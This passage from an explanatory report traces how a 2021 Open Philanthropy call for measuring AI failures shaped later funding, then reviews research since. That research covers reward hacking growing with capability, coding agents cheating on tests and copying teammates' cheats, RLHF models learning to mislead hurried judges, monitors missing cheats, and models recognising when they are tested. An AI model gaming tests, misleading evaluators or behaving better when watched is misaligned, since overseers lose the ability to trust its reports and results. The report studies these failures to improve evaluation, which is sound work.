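However, Open Philanthropy credited other sources for much of this. It said that its list of capabilities drew on an essay by Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders. It took two questions from the UK AI Safety Institute's research priorities. One was about models that deliberately underperform on tests. The other, perhaps the closest in the document to Steinhardt's ideas, was whether researchers can predict how smoothly performance will improve. Catherine Brewer wrote most of the text with Alex Lawsen. The 13 other people they thanked do not include Steinhardt, Barnes, Beckstead or Bergal, and neither the main text nor the acknowledgements mention the 2021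 call.

The 2021 text could still have had an indirect influence, such as through conversations with colleagues or through Karnofsky. But the overlap alone is weak evidence, since many people working on AI safety had come to worry about the same capabilities. Another funder, Schmidt Sciences, has a research agenda that aims first to "characterize and forecast misalignment", and its second aim includes developing measurements. These aims closely resemble the title of Steinhardt's call, but nothing in them connects the agenda to the call.

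The evidence that Barnes's later work had influence is firmer. In 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended several pieces of METR's research to applicants, including RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts at AI research tasks. So one contributor to the 2021 call did affect how the funder thought about evaluation, but through METR, which she founded afterwards.

### From measuring failures to testing capabilities

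The largest change between 2021 and 2025 was in why Open Philanthropy wanted measurements. In 2021, Steinhardt hoped measurements would persuade sceptical researchers and let customers and regulators compare systems. By 2025, 16 AI companies had made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and developers were considering "if-then commitments". Under these, a company agrees in advance to take a specific action, such as pausing training or improving security, if its model reaches a certain capability level. A poor test could then lead a company to miss a danger or to stop work without good reason.

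The 2025 criteria were more demanding than those of 2021 in some respects. Applicants had to connect each benchmark to a specific way in which a catastrophe might happen, and the tasks had to challenge world-class experts. Steinhardt had asked for precursors of new capabilities. In the benchmark section of the 2025 call, Open Philanthropy preferred direct tests of dangerous abilities because it wanted results that could "rule in" a risk. A high score on such a test would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm, whereas a precursor only suggests that it might be able to later.

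Other parts resembled the 2021 call. Open Philanthropy again insisted that a test should measure what it claims to measure and that researchers should follow good scientific practice. It was still interested in the difference between what a model can do and what it does, but for a new reason. In 2021, the concern was that a coding assistant might fail its user by writing worse code than it could. In 2025, it was that a model might hide a dangerous ability from its testers, or that the testers might not try hard enough to bring it out. Open Philanthropy also asked for ways to give outside evaluators access to companies' models without weakening security, which was not among Steinhardt's five topics.

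In 2025 the funder still sought work on both of Steinhardt's interests, alignment failures and capabilities, but in separate calls. Most of the failures in the 2021 request fell under a call for technical safety research, which offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, roughly 2.4 times the final total for all four directions of the 2021 request. One of those areas was the reward hacking of human oversight, which is very close to Steinhardt's topic of objective hacking.

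Open Philanthropy also later supported a kind of forecasting that the 2021 call had left out. Good Ventures records a two-year grant of $1,071,000 to set up a panel of AI experts who would estimate the likelihood of harmful capabilities. The 2021 call had sought forecasts based on measured trends, which Open Philanthropy judged in its 2025 call to be still beyond the field. It said evaluators could test what models do today but "struggle to predict what they'll be capable of tomorrow".

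## What has since been learned about the questions the call posed?

Researchers have published a good deal since 2021 on the questions Steinhardt raised, and he co-wrote two of the studies below. Nothing on record connects any of the studies to the April 2022 grants, so they are best read as answers to the same questions rather than as results of the grants.

### Does objective hacking grow with capability?

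In the call's companion post, Steinhardt mentioned a recent conference submission in which agents suddenly began to hack their reward. His description matches *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, so this research was already under way when the call appeared.

Pan and his co-authors trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They knew the true reward in each but trained the agents on slightly wrong substitutes, nine in all. Then they made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as capability rose, and in four of those it fell abruptly.

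One of the abrupt cases involved cars joining a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten cars average 20 metres per second when one of them merges. If that car stops on the ramp instead, the other nine can average 25, and the overall average rises to 22.5 even though one car never arrives. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp.

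All four abrupt drops came from the traffic and COVID simulations. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm, because an agent that flew better usually also scored better. The substitutes were hand-written formulas, but Steinhardt was more worried about flaws in human judgement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, came closer to that worry by studying learned reward models. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. In one version of the experiment, they generated n answers to a prompt and kept the one that the small model scored highest. The score from the large model, which counted as the truth, followed this formula:

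R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has shifted the answers from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero when d = 10, while the small model's score keeps climbing.

The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then used it to predict results for n up to 60,000. Steinhardt ranked this kind of quantitative knowledge as the most useful for forecasting. Their result on capability was more reassuring than Pan's. A model with 6 billion parameters over-optimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion, though two sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

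Gao and colleagues also looked briefly at how much feedback developers need. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely beat chance. Beyond that, more data helped, but they found no explicit law for its effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

Recent results on coding agents conflict. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of realistic tasks. However, newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. On a simpler set of tasks, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

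*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models hacked less on 30 large programming tasks. Each task had visible tests for individual features and hidden tests for the same features working together, and the paper measured hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. However, the worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size.

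The two benchmarks give different results partly because skill affects their scores differently. A model needs some skill to pass an impossible test, so a weak model may look honest because its attempts to cheat fail. On SpecBench, a weak model can produce a large gap just by writing features that do not work together. Some SpecBench failures were clearly hacks, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. Others may reflect a lack of ability, which Steinhardt wanted to distinguish from misalignment.

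Models differ in training as well as size, so comparisons by size are unreliable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a related model with extra reinforcement learning, and draws no conclusion about a general effect of scale from such figures. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) does report an effect of size on another failure, in which a model trained on insecure code behaves worse more broadly. Size explained about 45% of the variation among 13 models, but mostly because of those above 200 billion parameters.

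Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, made the most direct attempt at the kind of law the call wanted. Canale measured the effort needed to bring a failure below a fixed rate, and modelled it as aN^α, where N is the model's size. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. For adversarial attacks on text classifiers α was about 0.60, so a classifier ten times larger needed about four times as much computing power to defend. In a pilot on language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the figures differed widely:

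| Failure | Estimated α | Canale's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them | 0.89 | Undetermined |

Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models, but the spread of the estimates is a good reason to ask the scaling question separately for each failure.

Scale may also change how consistent the failures are. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions at least 30 times and separated repeated errors from random ones. Errors became more random the longer the models reasoned. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less consistent errors on the hardest. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit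 of a wrong goal. However, most of their tasks had known correct answers, and such tasks are a limited way to look for hidden goals.

A model's surroundings can matter more than its size. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each contained one faulty test. The instructions forbade cheating to pass that test. With the same model throughout, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, 94% when a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, and 4% when the record held only honest work.

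Agents may have taken the record as permission, or they may simply have learned from it a method that worked. Adding a single line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. This drop suggests that approval matters, but most agents still copied the code, which supports the second explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 was not susceptible and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

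Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they provide little evidence of how often one would arise in practice. Similar behaviour has spread among agents in real incidents, but how strongly it spreads is still unclear, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In one incident, agents that found the message board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

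### Do weak evaluators get misled?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which Steinhardt co-authored, reports an experiment very close to his idea of comparing hurried and careful judges. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual method of training a model on people's judgements.

Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged computer programs, with ten minutes for each. Careful evaluators without time limits had already established the correct answers or written thorough tests for the programs. The judges saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

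| Task | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model for this task | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general-purpose reward model | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

After training, judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly any more accurate. In the first row, the judges did worse than random guessing between the two possible answers. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

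Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. In the programming task, however, the researchers rewarded the models for passing the two simplest tests, a measure they chose to imitate how their judges worked. This measure agreed with the judges almost as well as the judges agreed with one another, but it was not human feedback. The researchers also did not vary the judges' time or pay, or the size of the models. Their results show that models can mislead hurried judges, but do not answer Steinhardt's question of how much more care judges would need to keep up with a stronger model.

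Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models that had become misleading on their own. Validating a deception test on a model trained to deceive is therefore not enough, because the test can still miss deception that arises naturally.

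Software now does much of the judging, and it is also less reliable on complicated work. In *ImpossibleBench*, language models that monitored other models caught 86–89% of cheating attempts on simple programming tasks but only 42–65% on tasks involving larger software projects. An AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments approved only 1 of 172 cheats on short problems. Accurate review did not prevent cheating, however, since 59 of 172 agents went on to cheat after seeing the rejected work.

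### Are emergent capabilities predictable?

Wei, Tay and colleagues adapted a definition of emergence from Steinhardt in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 improved suddenly at 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, a different family of models, did so at 68 billion.

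Models' failures could also mislead people. GPT-3 could not beat chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its design might be the cause. PaLM, a later model with a similar design, beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers keep score. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, all-or-nothing measures such as exact-match accuracy can jump while the model's underlying probabilities improve smoothly. For example, suppose a task has ten steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability p. The whole task then succeeds with probability p^10:

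| Success at each step (p) | Success at the whole task (p^10) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who recorded only complete successes would see almost no change between 50% and 70%, then a sudden rise that they could have anticipated by recording individual steps, where progress is steady.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six emergent tasks, they found that the probability that models assigned to the right answer improved while their accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, since jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require getting a long chain of steps right. They also could not use the smoother measure to predict the model size at which the jump would come. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, still describes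 abrupt improvements on particular tasks as hard to foresee from smaller models.

The argument over metrics also doesn't remove the practical danger. A ten-step cyberattack that works 35% of the time is a very different threat from one that works 0.1% of the time, even if the individual steps improved smoothly. Schaeffer's argument does offer a place to look for the precursors that Steinhardt wanted.

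METR, the organisation that grew out of Barnes's team, has tried to find a smoother measure of overall ability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best agents' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

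*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) models an agent as having the same chance of failing in every minute of work, so doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success. Under this model, an agent with a 110-minute horizon, meaning it completes half of tasks that long, would complete 25% of 220-minute tasks and 80% of tasks lasting about 35 minutes.

The trend has since steepened. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated estimates, puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling in less than four months. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the horizon at 80% reliability had reached three hours by April 2026.

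METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged set of tasks contains relatively few that the latest models cannot do, which leaves less evidence for estimating the longest time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI system that improved at a constant rate would appear to improve faster while its horizon was between 2 and 30 minutes.

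### Did forecasts hold?

In August 2021, shortly before the call, Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks, including MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects). A year later, he found that the predictions for both had been too low, by a very wide margin for MATH. However, progress was slower than the forecasters expected on a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberate attacks.

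Todd, who writes about AI, found in October 2026 that people had kept underestimating AI capabilities. He had scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, on measures such as FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark.

| Measure and target date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, mid-2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, mid-2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
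| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were more optimistic than most. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of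 them in September 2026.

Measured trends would have helped forecasters only if they chose the right one. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued. He also recalled treating scores as if they rose in a straight line. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the comparable rise from 10% is to 20%, but a straight line would give 12%.

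Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out too high. The forecasts in the table all concern capabilities or revenue, whereas Steinhardt wanted to forecast failures such as reward hacking and deception. There is no comparable record of predictions and outcomes for those failures.

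### What if a model recognises the test?

Steinhardt's criterion of soundness requires researchers to know the limitations of their measurements. Shah objected that a model might behave well in every test until it was able to misbehave. This limitation has become much more pressing since 2021, because current models can often detect that they are being tested.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans and 50% for guessing. Needham and colleagues warned that models might behave differently under evaluation, which would make the results a less reliable basis for decisions about releasing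 or regulating them.

Their experiment asked models directly, so it shows what the models can recognise when prompted, but not how often they notice a test unprompted or how often noticing changes what they do. The risk probably grows with capability, since larger models tend to know more about their own situation. However, Canale notes that nobody has tested this on models that differ only in size.

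This confound could bias the scaling curves that Steinhardt asked for. If larger models recognise more tests and behave better in them, a failure can appear to shrink with scale while staying the same in ordinary use. Canale recommends varying whether a model believes it is being tested and reporting the difference in behaviour, though neither of Canale's own studies did this. This check works only if the model takes at least one version of the test for real use, which becomes harder to arrange as models get better at distinguishing tests from real use.
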